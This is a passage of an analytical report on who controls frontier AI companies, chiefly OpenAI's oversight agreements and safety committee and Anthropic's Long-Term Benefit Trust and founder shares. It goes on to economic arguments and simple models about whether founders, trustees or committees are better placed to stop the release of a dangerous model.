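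California's agreement lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. A later attorney general could therefore let OpenAI out of it, but OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. Removing the committee's power to halt a release would break the agreement. For other material changes to the committee's authority, the Foundation only has to tell the attorney general in advance. For material amendments to the committee's contract, it only has to supply a copy.

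The Preparedness Framework is the easiest to change because it is company policy, which OpenAI can rewrite without asking the attorneys general and possibly, depending on the unpublished contract, without asking the committee. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU law. Not For Private Gain called this a watered-down version, partly because it mostly covers models released to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. The campaign also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive its planned stock market listing.

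### Who can go to court

The attorneys general have the strongest standing. California can sue in the San Francisco Superior Court over a breach of its agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI has accepted that court's jurisdiction. The agreement specifies no fines, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy.

Both states also keep their general power to supervise charities. Not For Private Gain argued that they could use it if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a case would be hard to prove without records of the committee's reasons, so the campaign wanted the attorneys general to require such records for important decisions. Bracy reported in July 2026 that the California attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

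Stockholders must own at least 2% of the company to sue over how it balances profit and public benefit, a stake worth about $10 billion at the restructuring. Microsoft owns enough to sue but has little financial reason to demand more caution. The Foundation also owns enough, but nine of its 11 directors are also directors of the company and would be among those sued.

California's agreement applies only to the two parties that signed it, so users, employees and members of the public cannot enforce it. Someone harmed by a model could still sue for the injury under ordinary law. But the Foundation's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity, depend almost entirely on two state officials to enforce its duties to them.

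## The legal documents of Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders have enough votes, through the Founder LLC, to elect the other three. At OpenAI, by contrast, the charity chooses every director of the business.

Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before this arrangement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Until the company listed in November 2026, common shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one and the Trust elected four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis of the charter by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The listing left the Trust with four seats and gave the founders control of the other three.

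### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and three of them carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
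| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the three board seats outside the Trust's control. In a passage Lichtenberg quoted, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually not affect the result.

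Class N keeps the largest outside investors out of these votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% after the listing. Their shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote, however large it grows.

Business partners can also apply pressure through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Other contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on its suppliers' financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautioned that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them as leverage. Still, revenue targets give a company a reason to release models quickly, regardless of who elects its directors.

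### How little stock the founders need

Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.68 billion. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund that it owns, and Lichtenberg put that commitment at 846.8 million shares. These figures suggest that Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares before the listing, of which the founders owned roughly 10%.

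In the listing, Anthropic and a few existing holders sold nearly $120 billion of stock at $83 a share. About $2 billion went to the existing holders, and the rest comes to about 1.4 billion new shares, for a total of about 18.3 billion. That would value the company at $1.5 trillion, which matches the valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The number of shares could be somewhat higher, because notes held by Amazon also converted into shares.

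The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. On this estimate, their joint stake is

- now: 7 × 240 million / 18.3 billion ≈ 9.2%
- after the gifts: 7 × 48 million / 18.3 billion ≈ 1.8%

With ordinary ten-vote shares, a 1.8% stake would carry only about 16% of the votes. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however much stock the founders own. Their Class A shares bring their total to roughly 57% today and 51.5% after the gifts.

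A majority of the founders decides how the LLC votes, so after the gifts, four founders who together own about 1% of Anthropic could decide every general vote. Lichtenberg noted that a founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their stock. If all seven founders did that, they would together own less than 0.2% of the company.

A shareholder can give shares away and still control their votes. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares held by two charities.

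The founders will have much less money at stake than Musk, who owns nearly half of SpaceX. They would lose less by delaying a profitable model, and also less if a disaster ruined the company.

### When the founders disagree or leave

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Seven founders voting yes or no can deadlock only if someone abstains, but if only six remained, they could split three to three. Outside shareholders would then have real influence over the result, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

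Founders can also lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to a draft of the prospectus described in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. This weakens the threat of walking out, which worked at OpenAI in 2023 when employees revolted over Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's founders could still make that threat, but they would give up their votes by leaving.

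The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. In the draft, a founder's successor also counted towards the three. If that rule is in the final version, founder control could outlast the founders, depending on who qualifies as a successor.

Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will elect the three seats. KSL reported that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so Class A holders will not be able to replace all three directors at once. The Trust's share of the board has no end date. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust "will run Anthropic once enough founders leave", though more exactly it would choose most of the directors who run the company.

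### Who the trustees are and what they may do

The Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic lists AI safety among the areas in which trustees should have expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for work in that field. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

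Anthropic chose the first trustees. Sitting trustees now appoint new ones by majority vote to one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic can put an executive on the committee because it is a controlled company, a status that KSL attributed to the Trust's power over the board.

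Law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. A body that picks its own members can keep its character, good or bad, for a long time.

Popular AI noted from the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. However, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. Both can be true if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. The pre-listing charter entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops presumed that this notice was meant to let the Trust's directors intervene.

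If the trustees believed that a new model was too dangerous to release, they could ask Anthropic for information. Under the 2023 terms, the company could withhold it only for reasons such as customer confidentiality or clearly unreasonable cost. The trustees could then urge their directors to act. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new board majority could order Amodei to stop the release or could dismiss him. Each step takes time, and the model may already be in use by the end, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself.

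Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected Narasimhan, and loops inferred that it had elected Liddell too. The committee gives directors elected by the Trust a direct view of safety matters, but it is unclear whether release decisions go to the board at all.

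According to Zinner, one of the four seats that make up the Trust's majority needs an additional approval. If that approval has to come from the founders or their directors, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself.

The other weak point is vacancies. The Trust elects a majority of the authorised seats, but its directors are a majority of the board only if it fills those seats. Jay Kreps resigned from one of them in May 2026, and it was still empty in early October, leaving three Trust directors and three others. Under the pre-listing charter, Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For several months, the Trust's directors, even voting together, could not have outvoted him and the other two on an ordinary matter.

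### Who can amend or dissolve the Trust

Anthropic has changed the rules on this more than once, and the rule in force since the listing is unconfirmed. The 2023 version is the best documented, because Morley and colleagues described the three routes they had drafted:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
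- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The drafters called the last route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. They said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. It objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

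The widely repeated figure of 85% for the supermajority comes from an older charter. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), a machine-made check, summarised that charter. By November 2025, changing the Trust's position in the charter took either 85% of the voting power or a separate route whose requirements included the consent of holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock.

The 85% figure was therefore correct for that charter, but Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026. loops found nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops presumed that some large majority of shareholders could still dissolve the Trust under the Trust Agreement, but that agreement was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether 85% of the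 votes would have been enough just before the listing.

The listing changed the arithmetic in any case. In June 2026, before the founders had their special share, Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported a Harvard Law critique along those lines. Outside shareholders now have less than half of the general vote, so they cannot reach a supermajority of it without the founders. If an 85% rule still applied to that vote, the founders would need the support of

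(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 70%

of the Class A votes, some of which are their own.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus differently. In his reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust without outside shareholders. Two facts support this. Anthropic created a class of stock for employees, excluding the founders, whose holders vote only on what Popular AI called "specified protections", and changes to the Trust would fit that description well. The older charter also included a way to overrule the Trust that involved the founders' shares.

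But "overrule" could mean setting aside one decision or permanently rewriting the Trust's powers. It also matters a great deal whether the employees need a bare majority or near unanimity. His reading is plausible but needs checking against the final prospectus and the Trust Agreement.

Anthropic has at least planned for the Trust's share to disappear or change hands. It wrote that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", in a passage KSL quoted. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

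Two unpublished agreements could settle much of this. The Trust Agreement contains the Trust's rules. The Voting Agreement, to which the Trust is a party, could require the trustees to choose directors in particular ways. loops called on Anthropic to publish both and thought it might do so as part of the listing. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, but it is unconfirmed whether they include either agreement.

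### Mission-bound, founder-controlled or both

Anthropic's structure combines founder control with mission-bound governance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the most power over who runs the company, because it can replace most of the board, which can then replace the chief executive. If the Trust did this, Dario Amodei could not use his votes to bring back the old directors, the way Mark Zuckerberg could at Meta.

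The founders have the most power over changes to the company's governing documents. In Delaware, a charter amendment or merger normally starts with the board and then needs shareholder approval. A board with a Trust-elected majority could refuse to propose giving up Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, and the founders could vote the change down if the board proposed it. This makes it hard for either side to abandon the mission alone. Stokel-Walker also described the structure as very hard to change, because several parties would have to agree.

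Whether Anthropic is better described as founder-controlled or mission-bound depends mainly on whether Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can rewrite the Trust's powers. If they can, the Trust can check them only as long as they tolerate it. In a serious dispute, such as an attempt to dismiss Amodei, staff might well side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman. Anthropic would then be controlled by its founders as a group, with employees holding a veto. If the founders and employees cannot rewrite the Trust's powers, the Trust has the stronger position, and it will gain further as founders leave.

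Even on the less favourable reading, to override the trustees the founders would have to persuade one another and a large number of employees, whereas Musk does not have to persuade anyone. This requirement protects the public only if some of those founders or employees are willing to disagree.

Lawsuits add little to the enforcement of Anthropic's mission. Stockholders would need about 24,000 Class A shares, worth $2 million at the offer price, to sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit. The Trust's single share has no economic value and would almost certainly fall short of that minimum, so trustees who thought the board was neglecting the mission would have to replace directors instead of suing them. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic and its long-standing stockholders could enforce the Trust, but they may not be eager to make the trustees stricter.

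### The four companies compared

The answers for Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI come from their own legal documents. Anthropic's answer on changing the rules is the least certain.

| | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can remove the chief executive?** | The board, but Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes and can replace it | Only a majority of the Class B votes, and Musk has 91.6% of them | The board of the business, which the Foundation can replace; nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards | The board; the Trust elects and can remove four of its seven directors |
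| **Who can stop a release?** | Zuckerberg; the board could try, but he can replace it | Musk; the board could try, but he can replace it | Altman or his delegate, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Management or the board; the Trust only by persuading or replacing directors |
| **Who can change these rules?** | Zuckerberg, with a board he elects | Musk, with a board he elects | The Foundation, with notice to California's attorney general for major changes; ending the state's agreement needs the state's consent | The board and the founders together for most charter changes; for the Trust's powers, possibly the founders and employees (unconfirmed) |
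| **Who can go to court if the company ignores its mission?** | Nobody, because it has no legal mission | Nobody, because it has no legal mission | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, and stockholders with at least 2% | Stockholders with at least $2 million of shares; no state official has a role like the one at OpenAI |

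## Economic arguments for founder control and for mission-bound control

A founder or trustee with the power to stop a model may not want to use that power. Economists and legal scholars have long argued about whom to trust with a company, but mostly with ordinary businesses in mind. A hypothetical case helps test their arguments on AI.

Suppose that releasing a new model would add $10 billion to the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but with a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone uses the model to cause a disaster, such as a pandemic. The disaster would wipe out the company and cost everyone else $20 trillion, half of it in lost value at other listed companies.

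### What each party stands to gain or lose

The founders' stakes in this table are real, and everything else is made up. Expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability.

| Who | Gain from release | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 46% (like Musk at SpaceX) | $4.6 billion | $690 million | +$3.9 billion |
| Founder with 13.5% (like Zuckerberg at Meta) | $1.35 billion | $200 million | +$1.15 billion |
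| Seven founders with 1.8% between them (like Anthropic's after their gifts) | $180 million | $27 million | +$153 million |
| Small shareholder with a millionth of every listed company | $10,000 | $11,500 | −$1,500 |
| Trustee with no shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone outside the company | 0 | $20 billion | −$20 billion |

All the founders profit on average, whatever the size of their stake, because a larger stake raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion. On these figures, a founder who cares only about money should refuse to release if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 150. Society as a whole loses on average from release if the chance is above about 1 in 2,150. Between those two levels, release benefits the founder on average but harms the public.

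Fear of ruin could make a founder somewhat more careful. A founder who has his whole fortune in the company and values each doubling of his wealth equally would still release the model if he expected to keep 1% of his fortune after a disaster. He would narrowly refuse if he expected to keep only 0.1%.

Of the owners in the table, only the small shareholder has a financial reason to refuse, because the disaster would damage the rest of their portfolio. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 Delaware case, a Meta shareholder argued that directors should take such portfolios into account. He pointed out that Zuckerberg and the other directors had their money concentrated in Meta, so their interests differed from those of most shareholders. The court held that the directors owe their duty to shareholders only as owners of Meta. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*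 (2024), a commentary on the case, agreed that shareholders cannot force a board to avoid harming the wider economy, but stressed that a board may choose to avoid such harm.

Dispersed shareholders are not a reliable safeguard, though. The same commentary notes that diversified investors encourage each company to take more risk with its own survival, since one bankruptcy hardly affects them. In the example, they lose their reason to refuse if less than $8.5 trillion of the damage falls on other listed companies. An expected loss of $1,500 is also too small to justify a shareholder's effort to find out how dangerous the model is.

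### Control as protection for a founder's vision

Economists used to explain founder control mainly by what a founder could take from other shareholders, such as excessive pay or favourable deals with his other companies. In their 2016 law article *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani argued that an honest founder would want control too. Such a founder has an "idiosyncratic vision", meaning a strategy he believes will earn more than the market but whose value he cannot prove to investors. He may be unable to reveal the details without helping competitors, or investors may know everything he knows and still disagree.

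The problem usually arises after investors have put in their money. If the product is late, they cannot tell whether the founder is unlucky, incompetent or hiding a failure, so they want the power to dismiss the founder or close the project. But using that power may end a project that would have made both them and the founder a lot of money.

Henry Ford clashed with investors at his first two companies. Investors controlled the first and wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. At the second, they replaced him, renamed the business Cadillac and produced the car he had designed. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani point out that Cadillac also succeeded, so the story shows why founders value control, but not that they are usually right.

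Google's founders gave a similar reason for keeping their extra votes. In a letter to shareholders that Goshen and Hamdani quote, the founders wrote that Google took more than three years to ship its first Android phone, and that the operating system took another three to reach critical mass.

Zuckerberg applied this reasoning to AI on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly and missing the most important new technology was a greater risk. Investors cannot check that belief in advance, and a chief executive they could dismiss might have to cut the spending after a few bad quarters. This is a good argument for letting Zuckerberg take a long-term financial risk, but he compared only losses to Meta and left out harm to anyone else.

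The argument also supports some kinds of caution. Ford wanted to wait when his investors wanted to sell. An AI founder might believe that six more months of testing will earn customers' trust and increase profits later, and control would let the founder resist impatient investors.

The $10 billion model is a harder case, because most of the benefit of refusing goes to strangers. In Goshen and Hamdani's theory, the founder pursues a profit that he will share with his investors in proportion to their stakes. They treat the pride, fame or political power he gains from running the company as a separate benefit that only he enjoys. A clear conscience seems to belong in the same category. Their theory therefore explains why investors would back a patient founder, but it offers no reason to expect that he will protect the public.

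Insulation lets a founder refuse the $10 billion without losing his job, but on the figures above he would still gain financially from release. His motive to refuse has to come from his conscience, his concern for his reputation or the law. He could also use his freedom to pursue what *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) calls a "costly, fanciful vision" that exposes the company to excessive risk, or he may misjudge the danger.

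Goshen and Hamdani argue that dual-class companies, where founders hold super-voting shares, give founders great freedom to pursue a vision but carry a high risk that the founder mismanages the company or enriches himself. They see a better balance where each share has one vote and the founder owns enough stock to win shareholder votes, because he then bears much of the financial loss from his own misconduct. Musk's 46% stake in SpaceX is close to that arrangement, while Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake in Meta is far from it. Anthropic's founders are even further from it, though the Trust's directors are a check that neither Zuckerberg nor Musk faces.

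### Should founder control expire?

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that founder control becomes harder to justify as a company ages. Its main example is Sumner Redstone, who was a brilliant dealmaker when he took control of the media company Viacom. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Investors with about 90% of the equity had no say in who ran the company. Snap's founders, who were 26 and 28 when it listed, could keep control for fifty years.

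In this account, founder control can become more harmful over time in two ways. The founder's abilities may decline or no longer suit a changed industry, and the founder may then hand control to a less able heir. The founder may also sell shares while keeping voting control, and so bear a shrinking share of the losses from their own mistakes.

Founders have little incentive to give up control even when everyone else would gain. Suppose that adopting one share, one vote would make Meta worth $100 billion more. Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake would gain $13.5 billion, so he would refuse if he valued control at more than that. A founder with a 1.8% stake would refuse if he valued control at more than $1.8 billion. The founders with the least stock therefore have the weakest financial reason to give up control.

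Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. The Council of Institutional Investors asked the American stock exchanges for a seven-year limit, according to *The Problem of Sunsets*.

Goshen (2019), in *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms*, replied that a safer governance structure is not better for every company. Founders can also have good ideas more than seven years after a listing, as Steve Jobs did with the iPhone. Goshen also cited a finding that the best 4% of listed companies produced all of the US stock market's net gain since 1926. If even a few of them needed a protected founder, a rule that discouraged such founders could cost more than it saved. *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019) likewise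 defended letting founders and investors set these terms.

The point about rare successes is strong, but Apple is an odd example. Its board sided against Jobs in 1985 and he left, yet he later returned and launched the iPhone at a company with one vote per share. Goshen's other example, Tim Cook, did not found Apple. The evidence on timing partly supports each side. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019) found that companies' valuations rise after they adopt dual-class shares and later decline, while innovation increases persistently.

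The proposed time limits may be too slow for AI. Meta listed in 2012, so a ten-year limit would have given its outside shareholders a vote in 2022. SpaceX and Anthropic listed in 2026, so the same limit would not affect their founders until 2036. Even then, directors chosen by ordinary shareholders would make the decision on a $10 billion model, and most of Meta's outside shareholders voted against even modest AI proposals in 2026. Time limits are designed to protect investors from a bad founder, so they would protect the public only when investors and the public want the same thing.

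### Why people might trust a body that cannot take profits

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* recounts the leading economic theory of nonprofits, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published in 1980. The theory starts with buyers who cannot check what they are paying for. Someone who pays for famine relief in a distant country, for example, does not know whether the food arrives, so a business could deliver less than it promised and pass the savings to its owners. Hansmann called this problem "contract failure".

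A nonprofit can pay salaries, but it may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it. Its managers therefore gain less by cheating, which gives donors some reason to trust them. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives nursing care as another case where this trust matters, because families cannot easily observe how well staff treat a patient.

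AI safety has the same feature. A customer can tell whether a model writes good software, but not whether the company tested it properly for rare and dangerous uses. The people at greatest risk may not be customers, just as the hungry do not pay for famine relief. By Hansmann's reasoning, the trustee in the table should decide about the $10 billion model, because she earns nothing by exposing outsiders to danger.

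However, OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fit the theory. In a famine charity, the ban on distributing profits covers the organisation that delivers the food. At OpenAI, the ban covers the Foundation but not the business that builds the models, so the business's investors and staff can profit. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the managers and engineers they oversee do.

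The Foundation owns 26% of the company in the example, so it would gain $2.6 billion from the release, against an expected loss of $390 million. Its directors could not keep the money, but they could give it to causes they care about. They are therefore less detached than Anthropic's trustees, who would gain nothing for themselves or for a charity they run.

Some scholars doubt the contract-failure theory of nonprofits. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argued that contract failure helps explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. More recently, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concluded that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and that comparing what managers of each would gain from cheating is the wrong method.

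These objections also matter for the trustee. She has no financial reason to approve a dangerous model, but she also has no financial reason to read the safety reports, ask awkward questions or risk a fight with the founders, so her sense of duty has to be enough to make her do these things.

### Who watches the guardian?

Shareholders watch directors because their own money is at stake, but nobody has an equivalent interest in watching a trustee. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call such trustees and charity directors "agents without principals". They argue that bonuses cannot solve this problem because benefit to humanity is too open-ended to measure the way profit is.

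Most critics expect such guardians to do too little, but Fried and Reiter warn that the guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and their own mission.

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Investors and several US states retaliated, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

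Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. The attempt nearly destroyed the company, and safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

This is a real danger, but two cases are a small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Public disasters are easier to count than quiet successes, such as the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested without any visible crisis. In the example, a guardian who blocks the model costs investors $10 billion, less than 1% of the company's $1.5 trillion value, whereas Altman's dismissal put nearly all of OpenAI's value at risk.

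Successful foundation-owned companies are less reassuring than they seem. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company. Fried and Reiter point out that both bodies need their companies to make money, which they spend on their beneficiaries. A foundation like this agrees with investors on most questions and would be inclined to accept the $10 billion. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust exist partly to turn down such money when they should.

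Anthropic's lawyers tried to explain who watches the trustees. Morley and colleagues said that one-year terms make the trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. Fried and Reiter put more weight on the stockholders' failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". They think it makes the trustees less dangerous to investors but less useful to society. It is unclear who, if anyone, can use it since the listing.

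These checks do more to deter trustees from blocking a model than from approving one. Stockholders have a reason to act against trustees who block a profitable model. If the trustees approve a profitable model that is dangerous, the stockholders gain and the people at risk have no vote. A trustee who wants to avoid conflict will therefore lean towards release.

### The pull back towards profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave the name "amoral drift" to the tendency of companies with a social purpose to lose it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains how this happens at a listed company. A bidder offers shareholders a high price and plans to raise profits by making the company "dirty", for example by polluting more. A shareholder who dislikes pollution compares

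premium offered, with (chance that his own shares decide the outcome) × (how much he minds the pollution)

In a company with millions of shareholders, the chance that one shareholder's decision determines whether a takeover succeeds is close to zero, so each shareholder sells. Boards know this and make the company dirty before a bidder does, to avoid a takeover.

Hart and Zingales suggested several defences for a founder who wants to keep a company clean, including super-voting shares and boards like those of charitable foundations. Founder control and mission-bound control are thus both ways to keep a company clean, but founder control works only as long as the founder still wants that.

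OpenAI and Anthropic are well defended against a hostile bidder, but according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, they should have guarded instead against their staff and the large technology companies that invest in them. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and rely on these investors for computing power. The chapter calls both groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by withdrawing.

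An engineer with $10 million of stock in the example company would gain about $67,000 from the release, against an expected loss of $10,000. That may not sway an engineer who believes the danger is real, but it could easily influence one who is unsure. Thousands of colleagues would have a similar incentive.

Altman's dismissal fits this theory. OpenAI's valuation was rising from $29 billion to $80 billion around then, and staff were waiting to sell some of their shares. After the dismissal, some outside investors considered valuing those shares at zero. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and Altman had once said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. But the chapter describes its account as speculative. Employees may also have admired Altman or thought the board had treated him badly. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that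 star chief executives have power over boards that does not come from formal influence over who sits on them.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. In an article that Board Agenda summarised in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", and that even creative structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. By that standard, Meta and SpaceX constrain only investors. OpenAI constrains investors better than executives, since Altman sits on both boards. Anthropic's Trust can constrain both, but the Founder LLC returns some of that power to the executives.

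Morley and colleagues set out the reply of Anthropic's founders, who believe that safety and commercial success go together, and that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If the founders are right, making money is part of the mission, and a company that pursues it does not drift from that mission. The argument is plausible when customers pay extra for a reliable model, or when revenue funds safety research. It does not help when a model is both profitable and dangerous, and a company could use it to defend almost any release.

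The *Harvard Law Review* chapter cites studies suggesting that foundation-owned companies resist pressure for profit better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. OpenAI does badly on this point because its two boards have nearly the same members. Anthropic's trustees are separate, although the chapter suggests that people with one-year terms are unlikely to feel like owners.

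Companies could also change how they pay staff. The chapter considers giving them more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents, as judged by an outside body such as the Trust. However, such awards typically run for three years, and some dangers take longer to appear. A company could instead pay staff in cash, raising the money through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The main concern in the chapter was that too few investors would buy such bonds from a private startup. Anthropic can now offer them to the public, but its listing alone raised well over $100 billion, and nobody has sold bonds like these on anything near that scale.

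None of these remedies deals with competitors. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to quickly take up whatever business a guarded company gives up. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model, a company that refuses to release its own reduces the public's expected loss by only $2 billion, not $20 billion. The calculation is the same for a cautious founder as for a cautious trustee. Tallarita concluded that the government "should quickly recognize its inevitable role in AI safety". The judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* similarly called state corporate law "a poor vehicle" for preventing harm to outsiders, since a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another.

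## Models of one person's risk judgment against a group's

Someone with the best motives can still misjudge how dangerous an AI model is. How often such a mistake leads to a release depends partly on how many other people must approve it and how many could release the model without approval. A small calculation shows how much these numbers matter.

Suppose a company has trained a model whose true value to the world, benefits minus harms, is −1 on some scale, so nobody should release it. No one knows the true value. Each judge's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A judge favours release if the estimate is above zero. That takes an error above 1, which has probability

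p = 1 − Φ(1/2) ≈ 0.31

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the judges err independently, the chance of release under various rules is:

- majority of five judges: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.17
- two judges who must both agree: p² ≈ 0.10
- at least one of four companies with one judge each: 1 − (1 − p)⁴ ≈ 0.77

For a good model, with a true value of +1, each judge favours release with probability 0.69 instead.

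| Who decides | Chance of releasing a bad model (−1) | Chance of releasing a good model (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 31% | 69% |
| Majority of five judges | 17% | 83% |
| Two judges who must both agree | 10% | 48% |
| Five judges who must all agree | 0.3% | 16% |
| Any one of four companies | 77% | 99% |

A majority vote of five judges does better than one judge on both good and bad models. A veto does better than one judge only on bad models, and it blocks more than half of the good ones.

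### When a veto is worth its cost

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three ways of deciding on proposals. In a committee, all n members examine every proposal, and it passes if at least k of them approve. In a hierarchy, each level examines only the proposals that the level below has approved, so a single refusal rejects a proposal. In a polyarchy, a proposal goes ahead as soon as one unit approves it. OpenAI's release process is a hierarchy, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that Altman has approved. The four companies together are more like a polyarchy.

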